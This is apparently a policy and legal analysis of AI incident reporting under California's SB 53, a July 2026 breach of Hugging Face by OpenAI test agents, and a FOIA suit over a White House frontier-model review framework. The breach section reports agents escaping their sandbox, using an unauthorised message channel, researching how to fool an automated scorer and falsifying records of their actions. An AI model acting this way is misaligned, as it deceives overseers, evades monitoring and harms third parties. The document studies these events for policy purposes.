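A broad ruling for xAI would hurt SB 53's publication requirements much more than its confidential reporting requirements. Bernal distinguished between laws that make a company address the public directly and laws that make it report to the government, and began with strict scrutiny only for the first kind. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as statutes whose transparency rules such a ruling could threaten. SB 53 has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part. Without the duty to publish, developers would still have to file incident reports with the state, and the public would still have no right to see them.

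## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026: an incident the law did not reach

Six months after SB 53 took effect, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had no duty to report the breach to California. Nearly everything the public knows about it comes from documents that the two companies and investigators invited by OpenAI chose to publish.

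### How the public found out

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of the company's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It had told law enforcement. The notice did not name the model responsible because Hugging Face did not know which it was.

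The notice did contain a practical warning for other defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. SB 53 would not require a company to include such a warning in an incident report.

The day after the notice, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes what followed. A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July, staff found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July. The attack had peaked between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took about a week to notice it.

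In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. It called these findings preliminary. It also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date, so readers could not tell that the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's notice. A week later, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for release, and that the models had also entered four accounts on other online services.

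OpenAI staff gave more of the history at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and the company published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. In the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that in late May an internal team had seen instances of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July had not understood the significance of this. Forlini notes that the technical report omitted the prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents and, unlike the post-mortem Hugging Face published in late July, contained no code.

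The outside investigation appeared on the same day. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had written in July that its models were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

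OpenAI set the limits of this investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and so excluded the signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The investigators also did not examine how the company had responded or what it planned to fix. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement, and it allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The private report belongs to the two organisations, and no access-to-information law covers it unless one of them gives it to a public body.

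Some public bodies hold records of the breach. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI also notified EU authorities. A US agency that received such a notice could probably refuse a FOIA request while an investigation continued, since FOIA exempts law enforcement records whose release could interfere with proceedings. Once the case closed, the agency would need other grounds for withholding records, such as Exemption 4, and would have to release whatever it could reasonably separate from the exempt material.

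### Why no report was due

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency services office (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quoted his remark and a later statement from the office that the law is not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

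The statutory definition of a critical safety incident supports Snow on most points. Two of its four categories, loss of control and tampering with model weights, apply only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody has reported either. A third applies only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify, but the Hugging Face breach did not reach the law's thresholds for deaths, injuries or property damage.

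It is less clear whether the incident falls under the remaining category, deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. METR found that the agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications.

KQED attributes the gap to the law's exclusion of safety evaluations, but that exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, and the behaviour in late May arose during training. The better argument for the state's position is that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as the developer's "controls or monitoring", or that small falsifications did not materially increase catastrophic risk. A lawyer for the state could have argued the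 opposite, particularly since OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

If the breach had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it. If discovery was on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. A regulator might instead have counted from late May, when one team saw the early signs, because the law does not make clear whose knowledge inside a company starts the 15-day period.

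A filed report would not have reached the public directly, because nobody can obtain these reports through a records request, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out when the law was new. The state could have passed the report to other officials, but Hugging Face, the victim, is not among the recipients the act names. The report could also have contained much less than what OpenAI published, because the law requires so little.

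Some records of the breach may be easier to obtain because it did not meet the threshold for a critical safety incident. SB 53's secrecy clause protects reports of such incidents. If OpenAI wrote to Cal OES about the breach voluntarily, that letter arguably falls outside the clause, and the office would need another exemption to withhold it. The same applies to the office's own analysis of why the event did not qualify, so a requester could reasonably ask for both. On this reading, a company that volunteers an account of a near miss would get weaker protection than one required to report a disaster.

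### Whether secrecy brings in more reports

That consequence matters to the main argument for confidentiality, that companies report more, and more frankly, when the public cannot read their reports. A developer usually knows about a failure long before any official does. If its report will become public, its lawyers must consider lawsuits, customers and attackers looking for the same weakness, so they will read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly and keep the description short. Penalties do little to prevent this, because a regulator can rarely punish a company for withholding an incident it has never heard of. On this view, confidentiality deprives the public of a report that would have told it little, and gives officials a fuller one in time to act.

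The best evidence comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme, which NASA began running in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

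NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System addresses that fear directly. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of hazards and near misses. NASA analysts remove names and other identifying details, and FAA rules bar the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within ten days of an inadvertent violation can also normally avoid a penalty for it. NASA has received more than two million reports, and was receiving roughly 100,000 a year before the pandemic. It is hard to believe that people would have sent so many to the FAA under their own names. But the waived penalty also gives pilots a selfish reason to file, and the totals do not show how much of the reporting is due to confidentiality.

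The Hugging Face case shows a slight version of the same effect. METR's investigators wrote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but a company's own lawyers presumably feel more of this pressure than independent researchers do.

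OpenAI, however, published a good deal without a promise of secrecy or a duty to report. This is weaker evidence for voluntary disclosure than it looks, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called in the police, and OpenAI may have expected its role to come out. Other companies provide stronger evidence. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers searched their records after July and found similar incidents that had not been discovered or disclosed before. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed cases of their own. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Public attention seems to have prompted these admissions, whereas the state's confidential channel, open since January, has had no visible result.

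Reports under SB 53 are secret, and the law withholds even their number from the public until an annual summary appears, which makes it hard to test the claim that secrecy increases reporting. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Earlier surveys found little openness. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, recorded a fall in the average score from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It found companies especially opaque about how their models are used after release and what effects they have. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. These findings undermine the idea that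 companies will disclose enough voluntarily. They do not show that companies would be equally reticent if they could disclose in confidence, and a supporter of confidentiality could cite them as evidence that companies dislike publicity.

The comparison with pilots has a more serious flaw. A pilot who reports a near miss is an individual with a licence to lose, and one report among 100,000 can be anonymous. A frontier developer is a large company with a legal department and a duty to report, and there are so few developers that removing the name from a detailed report would do little to hide which company wrote it. In AI, employees who tell the state about dangers at work most resemble NASA's reporters, so secrecy is easier to justify for their reports than for their employers'.

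Aviation law protects companies too. A 1996 federal statute bars the FAA from releasing safety information that airlines provide voluntarily, if the agency finds that release would discourage them from providing it and that the information helps safety. But that protection covers only volunteered information. After an accident, the airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates and publishes its findings. NASA also publishes many of its near-miss reports, without names, in a searchable public database. SB 53 does the reverse, keeping the whole text of mandatory reports about the gravest events from the public while giving no special protection to voluntary reports about minor ones. US carmakers must report certain crashes involving automated driving, and parts of those reports are public.

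### Proposals to widen reporting

Lawyers and policy groups began to propose changes almost at once. In their July commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued that the breach showed a need for better information-sharing requirements. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

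Eighteen days later, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had declined to support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own network, nor the warning signs in May if those had stayed inside the company.

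Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Requesters might not have gained much, since the bill would have exempted developers' audit reports from the Public Records Act.

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The recommendations were to cover how to expand reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", along with outside evaluation and emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the research organisation published the same day, recommended mandatory reports of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposed independent investigations of serious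 events, rules on what data developers must preserve, and a trial of "safe harbor" protection for companies that report early and candidly. Investigators would share the lessons across the industry, which would bring AI closer to aviation, where lessons are shared even when the reporter's identity is kept confidential.

A week before the state's deadline, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argued that California must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report focused mainly on what officials need to verify companies' claims.

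The state's recommendations have the same emphasis. Newsom presented them on 18 November in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the Government Operations Agency wrote in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the main proposals, which include wider incident reporting to government agencies and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. Licensed independent verifiers would test models throughout their development and give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could also order an emergency shutdown, after which Cal OES would have to investigate and update its safety guidance.

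None of these proposals would open an incident report to the public. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office promises expanded reporting and "transparency into the dangers of unchecked AI", but the announcement includes no plan to publish reports or to narrow SB 53's exemption from the Public Records Act. If legislators only add events to the definition of a critical safety incident, the exemption will automatically cover the new reports. The state would then learn of a breach like the one at Hugging Face within two days, but would still refuse a member of the public who asked for the report.

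SB 53's exemption does not mention the verifiers' findings. Unless the Legislature exempts them, a requester could ask for them under the Public Records Act, and the state would have to justify withholding each part. Developers will probably press for an exemption, and the wording of any bill on this point will matter more to requesters than the reporting deadline.

The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts, and members can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI the week of the announcement to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The lawsuit may make more documents public than any records request, because court filings are normally open unless a judge seals them, and Bonta can demand internal records that OpenAI's invited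 investigators agreed not to examine.

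## The White House framework for reviewing frontier models: a freedom of information suit

A California statute keeps the state's AI incident reports secret. No federal statute does the same for the federal government's review of frontier models, so officials can withhold records of that review only if each one fits a FOIA exemption. In *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, a case in the federal district court in Washington, they claim that every record they found is exempt. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had asked for the rules of the review, the names of the organisations that get early access to models, and the legal authority for the scheme. The government withheld all 30 records on 30 October 2026.

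### The order, the framework and the clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. As Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes it, the order told agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the benchmarks measure hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold.

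The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask officials whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other outsider, and then let selected "trusted partners" use the model ahead of the general public. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), quotes a clause that protects the developer's model by making the government's early access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order requires officials to classify the benchmarking process, but it does not describe the framework as classified.

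Officials began deciding who could use new models before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. This led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau at first let only unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. Also in June, OpenAI agreed at the government's request to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted.

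On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the order had called for. It collects reports of flaws from across industry and decides which are most urgent. The White House did not disclose the participating companies, their terms or the program's legal basis.

Officials finished the framework around 1 August. Most of what the public knows about it comes from press reports of private briefings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which argues for a court order in the case, summarises reports that the framework covers closed-source models that could threaten national security, excludes open-source models, and restricts use of a covered model by the developer's employees during the 30-day review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who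 used it.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with invited companies. The White House did not plan to publish it. An official acknowledged to Axios that the framework was unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

### From the request to the refusal

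On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent its request to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) listed six categories of record, three each for the framework and GOLD EAGLE: the text or terms, the companies taking part or under consideration, and the legal authority. Protect Democracy also asked each agency to process the request ahead of others, which FOIA allows when a group that mainly disseminates information shows an urgent need to inform the public about government activity.

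ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had few staff to search for and review the records. Protect Democracy treated this as a denial of expedited processing and appealed. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not answer within the ten days allowed for decisions on expedited processing, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to resubmit the request by another route.

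Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the ordinary deadline for three of the four agencies. It could sue that early because FOIA lets a requester challenge a refusal to expedite in court without waiting for a decision on the records. With the complaint, it moved for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can make before deciding the case. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would require the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and release the non-exempt records, with a Vaughn index of the rest, by 30 September.

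Protect Democracy conceded in its motion that courts seldom grant such injunctions in FOIA cases. They have when a record would no longer be useful after a known date, for example during the 2020 census and during an impeachment trial. Protect Democracy argued that its case was similar because Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to renew a cybersecurity statute on which GOLD EAGLE relied, and because each new model went through the review before anyone outside could examine the rules.

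The two sides settled the timetable between themselves. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* mentions an agreement in September, and in a joint status report of 15 September Protect Democracy cut its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework;
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of taking part in GOLD EAGLE;
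- documents identifying the trusted partners;
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

Protect Democracy thereby gave up the lists of companies that officials had invited or considered. That left a small set of papers, some of which outsiders had already seen.

ONCD answered by letter for all four defendants on 30 October, twelve weeks after the request. Protect Democracy posted the letter and the index online, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes them in detail. The government had found 60 pages and withheld them all, maintaining that it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

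| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Such a document may not exist, or the four agencies may not hold it. The Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon helped launch the clearinghouse, but Protect Democracy did not send requests to either. A new request to those two departments would take little effort and would not have to wait for the judge's ruling.

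### The seven-page framework

The government needs only one valid exemption for each passage, so Protect Democracy has to defeat all three to obtain the whole text.

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified, under an executive order, in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. The government must show that an authorised official classified the document by the correct procedure and that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Judges seldom question the predicted damage. The federal appeals court in Washington asks little more than whether the agency's explanation is logical or plausible. Protect Democracy therefore has a better chance if it challenges the classification procedure.

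There is good reason to ask when officials classified the framework. In early August a White House official described it as unclassified. Protect Democracy based its request on that description and told the court that it did not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The government can reply that an unnamed official's remark does not determine whether a document is classified, or that the framework quotes a classified threshold. But if officials classified it after the request arrived, they had to follow a stricter rule in Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information. The order permits classification after a FOIA request only document by document, with the agency's head, deputy head or designated senior official taking part or directing it. It also forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

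According to Bot Mutiny, the refusal letter claims that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording matches none of the three classification levels in the 2009 order, which defines them by "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage". This may be loose drafting, but a judge would want to know the level, the date and the name of the classifying official.

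Courts hold that the government gives up a secret only by officially making the same specific information public, which the August briefing, a private meeting with companies, did not do. The briefing is more useful to Protect Democracy as evidence of how officials regarded the framework at the time. Officials may give classified information only to people who hold a security clearance and need to know it, so if company staff without clearances received the framework on 4 August, the government was not then treating it as classified.

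For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share warnings about hacking with each other and the government by shielding them from liability. Since 2009, a new confidentiality law has had to cite Exemption 3 to qualify under it, and the 2015 Act does. It gives agencies no discretion to release any "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" shared with the federal government under the Act.

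The framework does not appear to be a threat indicator or a defensive measure. A threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a software flaw, a way of defeating a security control or the harm that an attack caused. A defensive measure is a technique or procedure that detects, prevents or reduces a threat to a computer system. The government might argue that the rules for storing and logging access to a covered model are defensive measures, but the Act protects what others share with the government, and officials wrote the framework themselves. The claim could succeed for a sentence that repeats a company's warning about a particular weakness, but it seems very weak for the rest of the seven pages.

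The Act's expiry date does little to help Protect Democracy. When the suit began, the Act was due to lapse on 30 September. The Senate had voted to extend it to 11 December, and Protect Democracy expected the House to agree. Even after a lapse, the Act's expiry clause preserves protection for information the government obtained beforehand, and all 30 records date from before 30 September. A lapse would matter to companies deciding whether to send GOLD EAGLE new information.

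The 2015 Act gives stronger protection to the reports that companies send to the clearinghouse. If OpenAI had reported the technical details of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, the flaws its agents exploited and the harm they caused would probably have counted as threat indicators. A federal agency could then never have released them, even if disclosure served the public interest. A requester could argue with some force that an account of why OpenAI's staff missed the signs in May falls outside the definition.

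Exemption 5 protects internal government papers that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. Bot Mutiny reports that the government invokes three privileges under this exemption across the index, covering deliberations before a decision, lawyers' advice to their clients, and presidential communications. The deliberative privilege should not cover the framework if the framework is final. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court required release of papers that state or explain a decision already made, as distinct from papers that help an agency reach one. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), it held that a document is final when the agency treats it as its settled position. Officials described the framework as complete and briefed companies on it as the version to follow. The government will probably answer that a voluntary scheme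 binds nobody and so does not count as a decision.

Presidential communications privilege is broader, since it can cover final documents as well as drafts, and an agency may use Exemption 5 to withhold a presidential communication in its files. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed his own request for the framework. He went too far when he told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege", but his description of final agency decisions as "textbook public records" is better supported. In *Center for Effective Government v. U.S. Department of State* (2013), a judge of the same Washington court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had claimed as privileged. Officials had circulated it widely as an instruction to be carried out,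 and the judge objected to governing by secret law.

The privilege is even harder to sustain if people outside the government have read the framework. The appeals court held in *In re Sealed Case* (1997) that the White House waives the presidential privilege for particular documents that it voluntarily reveals to outsiders. The Morning Dispatch names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would learn the framework's details. If any of them received a copy, the government has a serious waiver problem. Its position would be much stronger if they received only an oral summary of the main points.

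Severance is the most promising route to a partial release, whatever the judge decides about the exemptions. The 2009 order requires officials to mark which portions of a classified document are classified and which are not. If the framework bears such marks, the judge can use them to see which paragraphs Exemption 1 does not cover. The threshold for a covered model might stay secret while the public learned how a developer applies, how long each stage lasts and which officials take part. In August, Protect Democracy asked for an estimate of how much of any withheld document was exempt and how the exempt parts were spread through it, relying on a 1977 appeals court decision, *Mead Data Central v. Department of the Air Force*. Courts in Washington presume that agencies have met their duty to separate the releasable parts, but a requester can rebut the presumption. Only seven pages are in dispute,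 so the judge could read them in private.

### The draft executive order

The draft dates from 24 May, nine days before the president signed the order. According to the index, it includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, about legal authority. The government cites it as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

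The government's position is strong here because a draft comes before the decision, lawyers' comments on it are advice, and an executive order is the president's own document. The foreseeable-harm rule still applies, but the government can plausibly argue that lawyers would write less candidly if their comments on draft orders became public within months.

That autumn, the Justice Department similarly refused to release a memo in which Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, gave the legal justification for accepting a jet from Qatar as Air Force One. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026), a White House official called this standard procedure for cabinet secretaries' advice to the president. Two nonprofits, the Freedom of the Press Foundation and American Oversight, are contesting the refusal. A ruling on the memo could help or hurt the government's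 case for withholding the draft order, but it would matter less for the framework, which officials wrote for companies to use.

Protect Democracy could argue that the government adopted the lawyers' reasoning, because an agency cannot keep legal analysis secret if it has expressly made that analysis its policy. But the appeals court read this exception narrowly in *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014). It let the FBI withhold an Office of Legal Counsel opinion about its access to telephone records because the FBI had not adopted the opinion. For the exception to apply, the published text of Order 14409 would have to do more than follow the lawyers' advice.

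Severance offers little either, because the only new information in the draft is in passages that differ from the signed order, and those reveal the changes that the privilege protects. Protect Democracy might do better to question the search. It asked for records identifying the legal authority for two working programs, and the government produced one entry, a draft that predates both. A later memo or a legal notice sent to participating companies may exist in files that nobody searched. If the agencies swear that nothing else exists, the public will at least learn that four agencies had no final document setting out their legal basis.

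### The messages about trusted partners

The 28 remaining records are emails, and one letter from the Commerce Department, in which the government told AI labs which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. The earliest in the index is dated 25 June, which confirms that the government was clearing customers for access more than a month before officials completed the written framework.

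The government withholds the messages, arguing that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. A list of a model's customers is commercial on almost any reading, and a company that guards such a list and gives it to officials in confidence easily meets the *Argus Leader* test. Exemption 4 is therefore the government's best basis for withholding the names, though it has three weak points.

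Courts have extended Exemption 4 to an agency's summary of what a company supplied, but not to the agency's own analysis. A developer may have supplied 50 names, but if officials cleared 20 of them, that selection is the government's own work. Protect Democracy mainly wants to know how officials chose, because it worries that they may favour companies for political reasons. A judge could accept that the names came from the developers and still order the release of any criteria, conditions or reasons that officials wrote.

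Another question is what makes a name commercial. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice*, a 2023 case about the drug used in federal executions, the appeals court held that the Bureau of Prisons had not shown that its suppliers' names were commercial information merely because publicity could harm the suppliers. The government must explain what a partner's name reveals about a sale. That should be easy if the partner is a paying customer, and harder if it is a public body or university that the developer gave free access.

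Third, confidentiality can fail for some names and not others. If a bank has announced its early access to a model, its name on a government list cannot sensibly be secret, at least where the announcement covers the same model and period. The government has to check this for each name, and a blanket entry for 28 messages gives a court little evidence that it has.

Exemption 1 seems a poor fit for emails to private companies. If officials sent them through ordinary accounts to people without clearances, the contents seem unlikely to have been classified at the time. The government may argue that the names are harmless individually but sensitive together, and the 2009 order does allow officials to classify a compilation on that basis. The argument makes some sense here, because a full list would show foreign intelligence services which networks had access to an unreleased model with strong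 hacking abilities. The argument would be much weaker once the model was on general sale, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were after the controls ended.

Like the framework, the messages fit the 2015 Act poorly. A customer's name does not describe a threat, and clearing the customer to use a model is a decision about access. The government could argue that the whole arrangement is a defensive measure because partners receive early access so that they can repair their systems. But that reading would exempt almost any document about cybersecurity, and Congress wrote a much more specific definition.

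### Secrecy, publication and the case since October

The government's public reasons are narrower than its exemptions would suggest. It relies on the danger to national security, the developers' confidential customer lists and the privacy of advice within the executive branch. Officials have also spoken as if publishing an unclassified text were optional, but FOIA requires agencies to publish their adopted statements of policy without waiting for a request, unless an exemption applies.

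A more careful defence of secrecy is that developers may join a voluntary scheme more readily if officials keep its details private, and that an attacker who knew how the government stores and monitors a borrowed model could plan around those controls. This supports withholding the security arrangements and perhaps a few names. It does little to justify withholding the length of the review or the list of agencies involved, much of which the press has already reported.

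Groups from the left and the right have asked the government to publish the framework. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), they accept that the government may have good grounds to withhold some portions, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Careful severance would release close to the same material, so the coalition and the government disagree mainly about how much of the text is sensitive.

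The coalition's more practical complaint concerns competition. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, a source told Fortune (2026), and smaller and open-source labs fear that the rules will entrench the large ones. A lab that has not read the framework cannot prepare for it or object to it. Open-source models are reportedly excluded, which lightens the burden on those labs for now, but the administration has considered extending the framework to them, according to The Daily Signal. The complaint is also relevant to the rule against classifying information to restrain competition, although Protect Democracy would need evidence that officials intended to do so.

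Protect Democracy also makes a safety argument for disclosure. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face breach within weeks, and evaluators are using them to improve their tests. But those evaluators cannot tell whether the government's review checks for the same failure. In August, a group of Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its standards for restricting models, with a classified annex if necessary (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Officials could use the same format to disclose the review procedure without the benchmarks.

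None of these arguments can defeat a valid exemption, but they matter to the foreseeable-harm rule and to an agency that is free to release more than it must. ONCD could waive the privileges under Exemption 5 or declassify the framework, but it could not lawfully disclose anything the 2015 Act actually covers. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Sean Cairncross, the ONCD director who carried out the June order, is leaving and that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, will succeed him.

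No court had ruled on the exemptions when Bot Mutiny examined the case on 6 November. Normally, the government would next file sworn statements defending the index, Protect Democracy would reply, and the judge would decide from the written filings, perhaps after reading the records. That could take many months, during which several generations of models will go through the review.

Congress may get the framework sooner than a lawsuit would. FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and Democrats take control in January. A committee could demand the framework and issue a subpoena if the administration claimed executive privilege. The committee could also publish what it received, unless the text was classified or it had agreed to keep it confidential.

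## Government tests of AI models and information shared between governments

The US government was testing unreleased models before the White House wrote its framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does most of this testing, and developers take part voluntarily. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed access agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on models still unknown to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers' cooperation.

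A single test can produce records including an agreement with the developer, transcripts of what the model did, an internal report, and correspondence with the company and with other governments. The institute sometimes publishes a summary, but anyone who wants the other records has to request them under access-to-information law.

### What the two institutes publish

The American and British institutes agreed to work together in April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises their memorandum, under which they intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They went further that autumn and tested two models before deployment, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI's publication list dates the two public reports to 19 November and 18 December 2024. The reports compared each model with named rivals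 on tasks in biology, hacking and software development, and the Claude report also examined the model's safeguards. The companies' agreements with the institutes stayed private.

CAISI's later public evaluations have mostly concerned Chinese models. It published one on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and another on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. In the period between those reports, it assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. These reports account for a small part of the 40 assessments.

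AISI has published far more, and it often names American models. In spring 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a broader report that combines two years of test results.

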